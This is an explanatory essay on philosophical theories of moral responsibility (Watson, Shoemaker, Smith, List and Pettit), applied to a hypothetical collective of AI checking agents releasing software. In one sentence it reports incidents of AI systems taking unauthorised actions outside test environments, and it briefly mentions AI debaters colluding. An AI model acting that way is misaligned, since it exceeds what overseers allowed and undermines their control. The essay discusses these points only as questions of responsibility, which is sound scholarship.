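# Attributability, Answerability and Accountability: Three Kinds of Moral Responsibility Applied to AI Collectives

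## AI collectives, group agents and the idea of moral responsibility

An AI collective is a group of AI agents, called its members, that divide work, exchange messages and produce joint decisions or acts. An AI agent is a program, in 2026 usually one that runs on a large language model (LLM), that works towards a goal over many steps and can act on other systems by running code, searching files or sending messages. Engineers build collectives largely because, according to *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), they can tackle tasks beyond the reach of any single model. When a collective causes harm, people want to know who is responsible. Philosophers have long debated what makes a person responsible for an act, and since about 1970 some of them have argued over whether corporations, courts and states can also be responsible, separately from the people in them.

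AI collectives come in several forms, and many real systems mix them. In the simplest, a coordinator, which *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) calls the "central planner", breaks a job into parts, hands them to sub-agents and assembles the results. The sub-agents often last only as long as the job. A standing team keeps a shared memory, such as a folder of notes or a database, so a mistake one member recorded in March can change what another member does in June. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper in artificial life (the study of life-like behaviour in artificial systems), persistence, memory and feedback could in principle let such a collective produce its own knowledge instead of only executing the tasks people give it. In a large, loose swarm, many agents interact as equals without a planner, and the group's behaviour emerges from their exchanges. A swarm's membership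 may change by the minute, and no member needs to know what the whole group is doing.

### A release decision

Suppose a company uses three checking agents, A, B and C, to decide whether to release software that handles customer records. The company's rule is to release only if (1) the tests passed and (2) the data use is authorised. Each agent looks at the evidence and answers yes or no on each point.

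| | Tests passed? | Data use authorised? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (1 to 2) |

The company has set the collective up to vote on each premise and then apply the company's rule, so the collective releases the software. If the three voted directly on the release, the collective would hold the software back, because B and C each reject one of the premises and so oppose the release. The data use was not in fact authorised, and the release harms customers.

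Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, traces the example to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who discussed it in 1986 in relation to courts with several judges. In List's version, three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which depends on three premises, namely that he did the act, that the contract forbade it and that the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different premise, so each premise has a majority of two to one. A vote on the premises therefore makes the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he is not. The release case is less extreme because one voter, A, did favour the release. With three voters, majorities for both premises require at least four yes votes, so at least one voter must have accepted both.

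A and C both misjudged the authorisation, and their votes carried that premise. A wanted to release the software, but C opposed the release because C thought that the tests had failed. B was right about the authorisation and also opposed the release. Since each premise passed by a single vote, any member could have stopped the release by changing one yes to a no, but B could have done so only by misreporting its own view of the tests.

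These votes could take place in a standing collective or a temporary one. The standing collective has vetted the company's releases for a year. A written charter sets out its purpose, the two-part rule and the premise vote, and a decision log records every vote and the members' reasons. The charter and log stay in place even if the company replaces the model that runs B. In the temporary collective, a script starts three agents from one instruction that contains the rule, counts their answers, triggers the release and then deletes the agents and their messages, so only the release remains by the time the first customer complains.

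### When a group is an agent

Did the collective itself release the software, or did three agents release it by following a counting rule? The usual starting point for this question is the account of group agency in Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. A group agent has its own beliefs and goals and can act on them, and its beliefs, goals and acts do not reduce to those of any one member.

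List defines an agent, whether or not it is a group, as any entity that meets three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can interact with its environment in a way that systematically involves both, responding to information and pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. These conditions are undemanding, and List accepts that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, imagines a small robot that rolls around a table top and rights any bottle lying on its side. The robot has a purpose, registers which bottles have fallen, and acts reliably on what it registers, unless someone turns off the lights or fools it with a photograph of a bottle.

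The standing collective plausibly qualifies by this test. Its log records its representations (such as "the tests passed"), its charter states its goal, and it acts on both through the premise vote. Pettit adds that an agent's purposes and ways of forming judgments allow observers to predict how it would respond to new evidence. He uses the point against those who say that a corporation, like a market, is only a web of contracts, since a corporation has a decision-making structure and a market does not. A year of log entries supports such predictions about the standing collective. The temporary collective made one decision, so an observer has only its instruction to go on and could as easily call the episode a joint action. On List's account, a joint action, such as carrying furniture downstairs or going for a walk together, involves no agent besides the participants. A loose swarm may be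 closer to his example of a crowd of pedestrians whose uncoordinated movements cause a stampede.

Some philosophers think that even the best-organised group is an agent only figuratively. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that crediting a group with a belief is an indirect way of crediting its members with it. The discursive dilemma is the standard reply. In the release case, the collective's verdict is to release, but most members reject that verdict, so it cannot be shorthand for what most members think. More generally, List and Pettit proved that, for questions linked as these are, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of judgments from the members, treat the members equally, deliver complete and consistent judgments for the group, and settle each question by the same function of the members' votes on that question. A consistent group must therefore sometimes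 depart from its members' views on some question.

The theorem alone does not show that groups are agents. A spreadsheet that applied the company's rule to three columns of votes would also depart from the majority on the conclusion, and nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent for that reason alone. List therefore also argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without an ascription, we have a provisional reason to think the ascription true.

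Whether anyone needs such ascriptions to explain what an AI collective does is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to build tools for answering it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) presents a framework meant to establish when a group of LLM agents acts as if it were a single agent with a coherent goal, and under certain conditions to rule that out. One proposed use is in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against one another. Debate works only if the debaters are real adversaries, since debaters who collude in effect become one agent with its own aim. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* uses information theory to measure synergy, a property of how the parts of a group relate to the whole, to tell integrated collectives from loose aggregations. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to establish when synergy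 emerges across different tasks and measures.

A critic can accept all these measurements and still object that groups don't literally have intentions. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez holds that only individual persons do, because only they have conscious minds in which intentions reside, and that groups have only "as if" intentions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) calls his the strongest sustained case against corporate agency. An AI collective does worse by this standard than a corporation, whose members at least have minds. If the AI members have none, nobody in the release decision literally intended anything.

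### What "responsible" can mean

Even if the standing collective is an agent, it may not be a responsible one. The word "responsible" covers several relations, and in the release case some of them hold without the others.

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. A's and C's answers on the authorisation, the company's choice of the premise vote, and the server that shipped the code were all causes of the harm. This does not show that anyone deserves criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but that leaves open whether they are to blame.

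A person can also be responsible because of a role they hold. The company may have a release manager whose job is to deal with whatever goes wrong with a release, just as a parent may have to deal with what their seventeen-year-old has done. The manager has to respond to the customers even if she never saw the vote and made no mistake.

Legal responsibility depends on what the law recognises. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end them by acting. A newborn has legal personhood but lacks the legal agency of a competent adult, while a corporation has both, since it can own property, make contracts and sue. The company that runs the three agents can therefore owe the customers damages. It may owe them even if nobody there did anything blameworthy, much as employers often have to pay for what their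 employees do at work. The collective has no property to pay from, and its charter is an internal document that gives it no legal standing. Fourie treats the legal agency of corporations as settled but the moral agency of non-human collectives as contested, so gaining legal standing would not by itself make a collective morally responsible.

Moral responsibility concerns whether an agent's conduct arose in the right way from capacities such as judgment and control, and so whether praise or blame is appropriate. Much of the modern discussion goes back to the 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment" by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. He began with the emotions through which people treat one another as responsible, which he called the reactive attitudes. They include resentment at an injury to oneself, indignation on another's behalf, guilt at one's own conduct, and gratitude for kindness.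 Strawson argued that these attitudes respond to the quality of a person's will, and that resentment rests on a demand for due regard. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I would not resent the accident.

Excuses and exemptions can both dispel resentment, and the difference between them matters for machines. An excuse shows that the agent did not flout the demand; perhaps the authorisation lapsed an hour before the vote and no check could have caught it. An exemption concerns the agent itself. Strawson thought that we cannot sensibly make the demand of young children or people with certain severe disorders, and that we instead take an objective attitude towards them, seeing them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Most people who repair, retrain or delete an AI agent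 take this attitude towards it and do not think they are forgiving it.

*A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* notes that people direct reactive attitudes at fully formed organisations and also at what Knudsen calls aberrant groups, which lack one or more of the capacities of a competent individual. Customers who learn of the release may well resent "the AI", but that does not settle whether their resentment is fitting. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and on many accounts resentment is fitting only if what it implies about its target is true. An agent that meets this standard is a fitting target of blame, whether or not blaming it does any good. Some readers take Strawson to imply that there are no facts about responsibility apart from a community's practices. On that reading, a society that came to resent AI collectives as a matter of course would thereby make them responsible,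 which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject the reading.

An older tradition explains responsibility entirely by its usefulness. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward in order to change future conduct. On this view, an AI collective could quite easily be responsible if penalties changed its later decisions, but a temporary collective, which makes no later decisions, never could. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is about the particular agent that did wrong, whereas Schlick's test picks out anyone whom a penalty might influence.

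### Could the collective be responsible?

List and Pettit hold that a group agent is morally responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- The group faces a normatively significant choice, one between options that differ as good or bad, right or wrong.
- The group has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to make normative judgments about those options.
- The group has the control that it needs to choose between the options.

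List's later version groups the requirements slightly differently, as moral agency, relevant information and free choice, and he treats them as necessary and jointly sufficient. They require certain capacities but do not mention human beings, and List sees no conceptual reason why future robots could not meet them.

The release plainly presents a significant choice, but it is less clear whether the collective can judge it. A group can judge only the propositions that its procedures let members put to it, and the three agents vote on tests and authorisation. Each agent may be able to say that misuse of customer records is wrong, but neither the charter nor the instruction gives the collective an occasion to say so. Adding a third question to the ballot, whether the release would wrong the customers, would provide one. The collective's capacity to judge therefore depends on its design, as List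 says it does for corporations.

The sharpest philosophical dispute is over control. A group acts only through its members, so it can seem that they have all the control. Pettit's answer, as Szigeti reconstructs it in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, is that a group controls an act by "programming" for it. When water boils in a closed flask and the flask cracks, one particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Likewise, the charter ensures that some member triggers the release once the premises pass; if A fails to do it, C will. Szigeti replies that this kind of control is not causal, and that only causal control provides the information about an outcome's origin that responsibility requires. The obvious repair is to make the group's control causal, but he thinks this makes it hard to maintain that the individual members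 also controlled their acts, as defenders of group responsibility wanted to.

That drawback may be smaller for an AI collective. Few people insist that its members A, B and C are each morally responsible, so there is less individual responsibility to protect. The collective's responsibility competes instead with that of the people who built and run it, and that competition matters a great deal.

One motive for holding groups responsible is that otherwise nobody may be. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, yet no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List uses the case, but he warns that a group is not responsible simply because individual responsibility sometimes falls short and the shortfall is undesirable. The shortfall might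 just be an unfortunate fact about morality. For the same reason, customers' need for someone to blame is no evidence that an AI collective is a fit target.

The group's responsibility, if it has any, does not clear the individuals. According to List, people can share responsibility for what a group agent does by enacting its decisions, authorising it or designing it. All three roles are relevant to the release. Someone at the company chose the premise vote, and a vote on the conclusion would have kept the software back. Someone approved letting three agents decide, and perhaps someone could have stopped the release and did not. They may all have acted reasonably, since a premise vote ensures that the collective's verdict follows from its stated reasons. Responsibility is already unsettled in real cases. Fourie discusses incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, in which AI systems took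 unauthorised actions outside their test environments, and observes that nobody has ascribed the acts to a particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests.

Some philosophers would add that "morally responsible" is ambiguous and can mean that an act expresses who the agent is, that the agent owes a justification for it, or that the agent is open to blame for it. Who is responsible for the release, and in which sense?

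## The three relations: attributability, answerability and accountability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers became interested in whether there are several kinds of moral responsibility because of a debate between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf criticized the view that people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", roughly the values by which they govern what they do. This view explains why we excuse someone who acts under hypnosis or from a compulsion, since the act doesn't come from her own values. But Wolf pointed out that a person's values may be the product of a terrible childhood. She imagined JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. He imprisons and tortures his subjects and is happy to be that sort of person. His cruelty comes from his own values, but Wolf thought it might be unfair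 to hold him responsible for it, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong.

In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Watson replied that "responsible" stands for two relations, and that the real-self view is right about one of them. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values and so reflects on her. She is accountable for it if others may demand that she act otherwise and respond adversely when she doesn't. Watson rejected Wolf's charge that attributability is superficial, because an act that comes from someone's values shows what she considers worth doing, and we care a great deal about that. His distinction lets us criticize JoJo as cruel while leaving open whether anyone could fairly punish him.

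Watson's example, which Luvisotto discusses in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* (2023), is a friend who betrays her ideals by taking a dull but secure job instead of a riskier one that might have enriched her life. I may think she made a bad, even cowardly, choice, and this is a criticism of her. But she owes me no apology or compensation, and I have no right to demand that she choose again. In many such cases, Watson says, the choice is "nobody's business". If she had broken a promise to me, that would have been my business.

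This difference explains why Watson made control a condition of accountability in particular. Holding someone accountable exposes her to sanctions, and sanctions are unfair to people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. My low opinion of the friend's choice makes no demand on her, so it does not raise the same worry about fairness. Lack of control still matters to attributability, but only as a sign that the act wasn't the agent's own. If a hypnotist made the friend take the job, calling her a coward would be false because the choice expressed nothing about her. Sanctioning her would also be unfair, because she couldn't help taking it.

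"Blame" therefore also has two senses for Watson. Calling a man's conduct shoddy blames him in the first sense, because it attributes the conduct to a fault in him. Blame in the second sense goes further and includes resenting him, demanding an apology or punishing him. Someone may judge that he deserves such treatment without treating him that way.

### Shoemaker's third relation

Building on Watson, Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that there are three relations of responsibility. He objected that T. M. Scanlon's theory, which ties responsibility to an agent's judgments about reasons, conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. To separate attributability from answerability, he used people whose feelings resist their own reasoning. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, recounts his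 example of a serial killer's mother, who judges her son to be a worthless human being but still cares for him. We learn something important about her from this, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to demand that she justify her care, because it does not rest on reasons.

Shoemaker's book *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015) gives the fuller version of the theory. Shoemaker accepts Strawson's idea that the reactive attitudes respond to the quality of a person's will, but he thinks "will" covers a person's character, her judgments about what is worth doing, and her regard for other people. Each of the three has its own pair of emotional responses. The table follows the summary in Talbert's (2016) review, also titled *Responsibility from the Margins*.

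| Relation | What it assesses | Pair of responses | Capacity it requires | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Quality of character | Admiration and disdain | A character, made up of cares and commitments that acts can express | You think less of a friend who gives up her ideals for a safe job |
| Answerability | Quality of judgment | Pride and regret | The ability to weigh the reasons for an act against the reasons for not doing it | A manager regrets hiring the weaker of two applicants |
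| Accountability | Quality of regard for others | Gratitude and anger | Empathy, which lets the agent take up another person's point of view | You are angry with a friend who told your secret to amuse a dinner party |

For Shoemaker, a person's character includes her evaluative commitments and also things she cares about without judging them valuable, as the killer's mother does. Animals and very young children may have no character in this sense. An adult has one, but a particular act may fail to express it, as when a compulsion makes someone wash his hands for the tenth time. But in scrupulosity, a compulsive disorder that makes people obsess about their own moral failings, the obsession may fit the person's values, in which case her conduct can still be attributable to her. Attributability does not require the ability to recognise moral reasons, so JoJo qualifies. Talbert expects some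 readers to doubt that we can morally assess someone for cares unconnected to her judgments.

Luvisotto places attitudes like disdain between resentment and Strawson's objective attitude. When I think less of a friend for taking the safe job, I still see her as a member of my ethical community, but I judge her as an onlooker and have no claim on her. Luvisotto observes that being falsely called lazy stings in a way that being falsely called a Gemini does not.

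To ask someone to answer for an act is to ask what reasons she saw for doing it. Some "why" questions call only for an explanation. Smith (2012) gives the example "Why are you so short?" in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title. Hubbs imagines asking someone why he keeps sneezing. If he says that sneezing wards off pathogens, he has named a benefit but hasn't justified the sneezing, because he wasn't sneezing to get that benefit.

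For Shoemaker, an answerable agent needs more than reasons for what she did. The manager must also be able to say why she hired this applicant instead of the other, so she must be able to see the facts in the other's favour as reasons. Without that ability she couldn't regret her decision, since regret involves looking back at an option she might have taken. Other people respond to the quality of her judgment with approval or disapproval, which need not involve anger.

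Accountability concerns how we treat one another. Shoemaker thinks anger is a fitting response to what he calls slights, which include objectionable behaviour that falls short of being wrong. If a friend told my secret to amuse a dinner party, I would want him not only to know that I am angry but also to see what he did from my side and acknowledge it. He can't do this without some capacity for empathy. As Talbert reports it, this is the capacity to come to see facts about another person's perspective as possible reasons, or to come to feel what that person feels. An agent that can reason about people's interests but has no feelings might therefore still have the capacity in the first sense.

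In 2011 Shoemaker put more weight on sanctions. An agent was accountable if others could hold him to account for flouting the demands that define a relationship. Holding him to account meant sanctioning him, whether by expressing a reactive attitude (even with just an angry word), by shaming him in public or by doing something more damaging. This differs from accountability in the governance sense, which means having to report to an overseer.

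### People at the margins

Shoemaker's main evidence that the relations are distinct comes from people who have some of the capacities in the table but lack others. His 2015 book discusses conditions including psychopathy, dementia, clinical depression, autism and intellectual disability. He starts from our ambivalence towards people with these conditions, which he takes to suggest that they are responsible in some ways but not others.

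Suppose a man with psychopathy cheats an elderly neighbour out of her savings and enjoys it. His conduct expresses what he cares about, so it is attributable to him even if he is bad at recognising the force of moral considerations, and disdain for his cruelty is fitting.

Answerability is less clear. The man can tell us why he chose this neighbour, perhaps because she was rich and trusting, so he had reasons of a kind. But Shoemaker holds that psychopaths have serious deficits in seeing facts about other people's perspectives as even "reasonish". On this account, the man never weighed the neighbour's fear of poverty as a reason, so he made no comparison that we could criticise, and he can't regret the choice except in an attenuated sense. Shoemaker concludes that disapproval of the man's judgment is inappropriate, even though the man does judge that her interests give him no reasons.

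He isn't accountable either. The neighbour can make him aware that she is angry, but she can't get him to appreciate what he did to her, which for Shoemaker is the aim of this kind of anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a related argument to Shoemaker's 2011 article and to Neil Levy. On this argument, someone who breaks a moral norm he can't understand can fail to respect other people, but he can't disrespect them in the sense that calls for blame.

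Talbert is not fully persuaded. When most of us call someone cruel, we disapprove of him, partly because of the judgments he is disposed to make, so it is odd to say that disdain fits him but disapproval doesn't. Talbert expects Shoemaker to reply that he means a particular emotion and doesn't care what we call it.

Talbert also doubts that anger has to aim at being understood. We are angry with committed torturers and Mafiosi even when we have very little hope that they will understand, and with dead people, who cannot. Shoemaker could say that a Mafioso, unlike a psychopath, has a dormant capacity for empathy, but it is hard to see why that should make so much difference if nobody expects him to use it. If anger can be fitting without any prospect of a reply, the neighbour's anger may be fitting too, and the case would not show that accountability requires empathy.

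Even if Shoemaker is right about psychopathy, the case can't separate answerability from accountability, since the man is neither answerable nor accountable. Shoemaker tries to separate them with two other conditions. He suggests that some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum can compare reasons well but have an impaired capacity for empathy, so they are answerable but not accountable. He finds the reverse in some adults with a mild intellectual disability. If such a man hurts his sister, criticising his moral judgment may be unfitting, but demanding that he "feel what he has done" can be fully fitting, because he can do so without any difficult weighing of reasons.

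These two cases are stronger together than either is alone. If there were only one kind of responsibility and it came in degrees, that would explain why some people are open to mild responses but not severe ones. It wouldn't explain why one person is open to disapproval but not anger while another is open to anger but not disapproval. However, the argument depends on the psychological facts. An autistic person with ordinary empathy is as accountable as anyone else. One who doesn't share other people's feelings but does see their interests as reasons might also be accountable, if either form of empathy is enough.

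Dementia complicates matters because a person's capacities change over time. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still be as tender towards his wife as he always was, after he has lost the ability to compare options. By Shoemaker's criteria, the tenderness could be attributable to him, which would make admiration fitting, but it would make no sense to ask him why he went out without a coat instead of wearing one. If he insults her, whether her anger is fitting depends on how far he can still take up her point of view, which may change from day to day.

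Shoemaker's method treats our emotional responses as evidence about responsibility, and he later set out the difficulties with this in *Responsibility* (2020). Many theorists, he notes, accept that someone is responsible for something if and only if it would be appropriate to hold her responsible for it. But they disagree about which responses count as holding someone responsible, and it is hard to choose among them without already having a view of what responsibility is. One of his examples is hurt feelings. If I throw away a present because I have no room for it, I may hurt the person who gave it to me, even though I feel only goodwill towards her. If hurt feelings count, then responsibility doesn't always depend on the quality of someone's will, so a theorist who thinks it does needs a reason to exclude them that doesn't already assume that view.

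He also raises the possibility that responsibility doesn't depend on emotions at all. Derk Pereboom imagined rational beings who care about right and wrong and hold one another to account, but feel no resentment, indignation or guilt. If such beings are possible, human emotions may be a poor guide to what responsibility requires. Bennett (2019), in *Shoemaker on sentiments and quality of will*, doubts that Shoemaker has established his threefold division. Bennett suggests that it may rest on empirical claims about how emotions are structured, and argues that Shoemaker hasn't adequately supported those claims.

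### Anniversary and Cheating

Two examples from the 2011 article involve no unusual psychology. Both concern George and Martha, who have been married for several years. In Anniversary, Martha drops more forceful hints each year about the present she would like. George misses them every time and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and no longer looks forward to the day. In Cheating, Martha finds conclusive evidence that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him.

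Shoemaker uses the two cases to show that Martha can hold George responsible in two ways. In Anniversary she is disappointed that he has not lived up to her hopes for the marriage. She blames him privately, without resenting him or wanting him sanctioned, so she holds him answerable. In Cheating he has violated the minimal demands of the marriage. She resents him, shows it and wants to make him suffer for what he did, so she holds him accountable. Smith, who thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, replies that the affairs are simply a more serious failing.

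If Shoemaker is right, there are two ways to be answerable without being accountable. Someone may lack a capacity that accountability requires, as he thinks some autistic people do. Or someone may have all the required capacities but violate no demand, like George with his carnations. The three checking agents' release of the customer records can't be the second kind, because customers can certainly demand that nobody use their records without authorisation. So anyone who thinks the collective is answerable but not accountable for the release has to identify a required capacity it lacks.

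### Attributionism and failure attribution

Attributability is a relation between an agent and an act, while attributionism is the theory that people are blameworthy for the objectionable judgments their acts express. The term "attributionism" seems to have come from Levy's 2005 article *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. Watson accepts that acts are attributable to people but doesn't accept attributionism, because he thinks accountability has further conditions. Attributionists reject those conditions, so they don't excuse people because of a terrible upbringing, a lack of control or an inability to recognise that what they do is wrong. Watson could hesitate to sanction JoJo because it might be unfair, but an attributionist would see no such obstacle to blaming him.

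Luvisotto thinks that the similar names "attributionism" and "attributability" have misled philosophers. Levy contrasted attributionism with volitionism, the view that people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen, and said that the two theories corresponded neatly to Watson's distinction. Luvisotto argues that, as a result, many philosophers now treat Watson's two kinds of responsibility as rival theories of a single kind and overlook attributability itself.

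Failure attribution is the technical task of finding which member or step in a group of AI agents caused a bad outcome, so that engineers can fix it. For the release decision, an engineer could change one answer at a time and recount the votes. By this measure, B's honest yes on the tests was as much a cause of the release as A's mistaken yes on the authorisation. The engineer could trace every cause and still not know whether the release expressed any commitment of B's or of the collective's.

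### Eight combinations

If the three relations are independent, they can hold or fail to hold between an agent and a particular act in eight combinations. The same person can fall under different combinations for different acts. Some of the examples below use Shoemaker's point that someone can act on a whim that shows a lack of regard for others but reveals nothing about her character.

| Attributable | Answerable | Accountable | Example |
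|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | George in Cheating |
| Yes | Yes | No | George in Anniversary, or an autistic person as Shoemaker describes the condition. **This is the combination at issue for AI collectives.** |
| Yes | No | Yes | An adult with a mild intellectual disability who often teases his sister and hurts her |
| Yes | No | No | The man with psychopathy who cheats his neighbour |
| No | Yes | Yes | A considerate driver who takes the last disabled parking space on a whim, though he sees why he shouldn't |
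| No | Yes | No | A diner who orders the fish instead of the lamb on a whim and can compare the two |
| No | No | Yes | An adult with a mild intellectual disability who is usually kind but hides his sister's keys on a whim |
| No | No | No | A puppy that destroys a couch |

The standing collective is the better candidate for the marked combination because it has a charter and a year of decisions, so it may have commitments of its own that the release expresses. The temporary collective has made only one decision and has hardly had time to acquire a character. If it is answerable for the release at all, it may be answerable as the diner is, for a choice that reveals nothing lasting about the agent that made it.

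## Whether there are three kinds of responsibility or only one

The eight combinations are possible only if the three relations can occur independently of one another. Smith thinks they can't, because she holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She argues that what Shoemaker calls attributability is not responsibility at all, and that what he calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. If she is right, anything answerable for wrongly releasing the customer records must also be the sort of thing it makes sense to blame for it.

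### Smith's argument

Smith calls her theory the rational relations view. It has four main steps.

1. Someone is morally responsible for something if and only if it would make sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it.
2. The demand makes sense only if the thing reflects her evaluative judgments, meaning what she takes, whether or not she says so, to count for or against something.
3. Moral criticism always carries this demand, at least implicitly. So calling someone cowardly presupposes that she is answerable, and attributability without answerability is not responsibility.
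4. Resentment and reproach presuppose answerability and nothing further about the agent. They are harsher than disappointment because the failing is more serious, such as the violation of an obligation to someone.

The words "in principle" matter in the first step because Watson's friend who takes the safe job may owe nobody an explanation, but it would still make sense to ask her for one, so for Smith she is answerable. She need not remember her reasons or ever have thought about them consciously, as long as she had them and we can reasonably expect her to defend them. A script that deletes the temporary collective's messages therefore doesn't settle whether the collective was answerable for the release.

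The second step makes people responsible for much more than their choices. Smith includes most beliefs, desires and emotions, what people notice, and what they unintentionally leave undone. If I never notice that a colleague is trying to speak in meetings, this may show how little I think her views matter.

A person can be answerable without being at fault, since someone who can justify what she did has answered for it and deserves no criticism. For Smith, responsibility makes a person open to criticism if she violated a moral norm.

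### The man who fears spiders

Shoemaker's first example against this view is a man who fears spiders but sincerely says they aren't dangerous. The fear reflects a judgment that spiders are dangerous, so Smith can say the man is answerable for the fear, and also for his belief that they aren't. But he surely hasn't judged that it is a good idea to hold conflicting attitudes. We hold people responsible for being irrational, so Shoemaker concludes that the man's irrationality is attributable to him even though he isn't answerable for it.

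Smith replies that "responsible for his irrationality" can mean two things. It could mean that he is responsible for the way his mind is arranged, and she agrees that he isn't answerable for that. But she thinks people usually mean that he is responsible for the fear and the belief, which together make him irrational. She compares him to a woman who feels contempt for non-white people and refuses to hire them. Once we know that the woman is responsible for the contempt and the refusals, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. When we call the man irrational, we are asking him to reconsider, because his two judgments can't both be right. Smith means ordinary inconsistency here and doesn't hold people responsible for genuine phobias.

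Shoemaker pointed out to Smith that the comparison is imperfect. Each of the racist's attitudes is objectionable by itself, whereas fearing spiders and thinking them harmless may be objectionable only in combination. Smith answers that one of the two attitudes must be mistaken, even if we don't know which, so we are criticising the man who holds both for an unjustified attitude. This seems right when the fear and the belief are about the same spiders.

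Smith's approach works less smoothly for a group. If the three checking agents voted separately on the tests, the authorisation and the release, the collective's verdicts would conflict even though no individual agent's did. On this approach we should ask the collective to reconsider one of the three verdicts, but that makes sense only if the collective has some way of reconsidering.

### The mother of the serial killer

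Smith has two objections to the case of the mother who still cares for her murderous son. The first is that her care probably does rest on reasons. A mother who had put the boy up for adoption and never saw him again presumably wouldn't feel it, and Smith doubts that a mother whose son had never shown her any kindness would either. If someone asked the mother why she still cares, she could talk about their life together. These reasons may be too weak to justify caring for a murderer, but people often act on weak reasons. She also doesn't have to endorse them, just as someone with sincerely egalitarian views may still find herself treating a stranger's race as a reason not to trust him.

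Shoemaker had considered this reply and thought the shared history probably only explains the mother's care, as evolution explains sneezing. Smith admits that she can't prove him wrong. She also considers the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people often make up justifications for their moral reactions afterwards, which seems to favour Shoemaker. But Haidt allows that the quick reactions may involve appraisals, so his finding doesn't show that they involve no evaluative judgment.

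Hubbs, who defends Smith's side, is willing to suppose that the mother has no answer, but he denies that this makes it pointless to ask her for one. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that the question "Why?" can be appropriate even when it has no answer. If I ask a man why he is drumming his fingers, he accepts the question if he says "no reason" but rejects it if he says "I didn't know I was". Hubbs applies the idea to a man who knows that no evidence supports his racist attitudes but keeps insulting people because of them. The man can say nothing in defence of these attitudes, and that is what is wrong with them. So an agent can be answerable without having an answer. The argument is convincing about racist attitudes, which ought to respond to evidence, but less so about a mother's love, which few people think needs evidence.

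Shoemaker's later theory counts cares, as well as evaluative commitments, as part of character, which explains why the mother's care reflects on her. Shoemaker (2018) adds in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* that the two usually form clusters in which each strengthens or tempers the other. The mother's care can therefore belong to her character even though she judges that her son doesn't deserve it. Admiration and disdain are fitting if they appraise that character correctly, and neither is a demand that she justify anything.

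Smith's second objection still applies to this account. Why should we call the mother *responsible* for a care that doesn't rest on reasons? In 2020 Shoemaker answered that nothing is deeper or more important in our dealings with one another than character, and that we sometimes reorganise our lives around other people's traits. But we also reorganise our lives around other people's illnesses without holding them responsible for being ill.

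### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

Smith argues for this point with the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In 2011 Shoemaker proposed that a feature of someone's psychology is attributable to her if it is central to her motivation and helps explain her motives and attitudes in moral and other normative matters. OCD meets this test. A woman who has to clean and check things repeatedly may be unable to have normal relationships, and other people may call her neurotic or compulsive and decide how to deal with her on that basis. Severe depression and Tourette syndrome can also shape a person's motives. Yet most of us don't think people are responsible for these conditions, and Smith argues that this is because they aren't answerable for them.

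Ordinary criticism seems to follow the same pattern. Smith imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a badly injured friend in hospital. When the critic learns that Joe has severe OCD, she takes it back and says she was wrong about him. Smith thinks this shows that "coward" implied that Joe had weighed the reasons badly and could be asked to answer for that, as well as describing his psychology.

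Shoemaker's later theory avoids the objection by narrowing the test. Under the earlier test, a feature only had to explain what someone does. Now an act is attributable to someone only if it expresses her cares or commitments. Joe's absence may express neither, since he may care a great deal about his friend. Both theories now imply that Joe isn't a coward, so the example can't be used to decide between them.

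To decide between them, we need someone whose conduct expresses what he cares about but not what he judges. By Shoemaker's criteria, the man with Alzheimer's disease who is still tender towards his wife could be an example. Smith could reply that if the man comforts his wife because she is crying, he is treating her distress as a reason, even if he can no longer plan his week. His kindness would then reflect an evaluative judgment, although a simple one.

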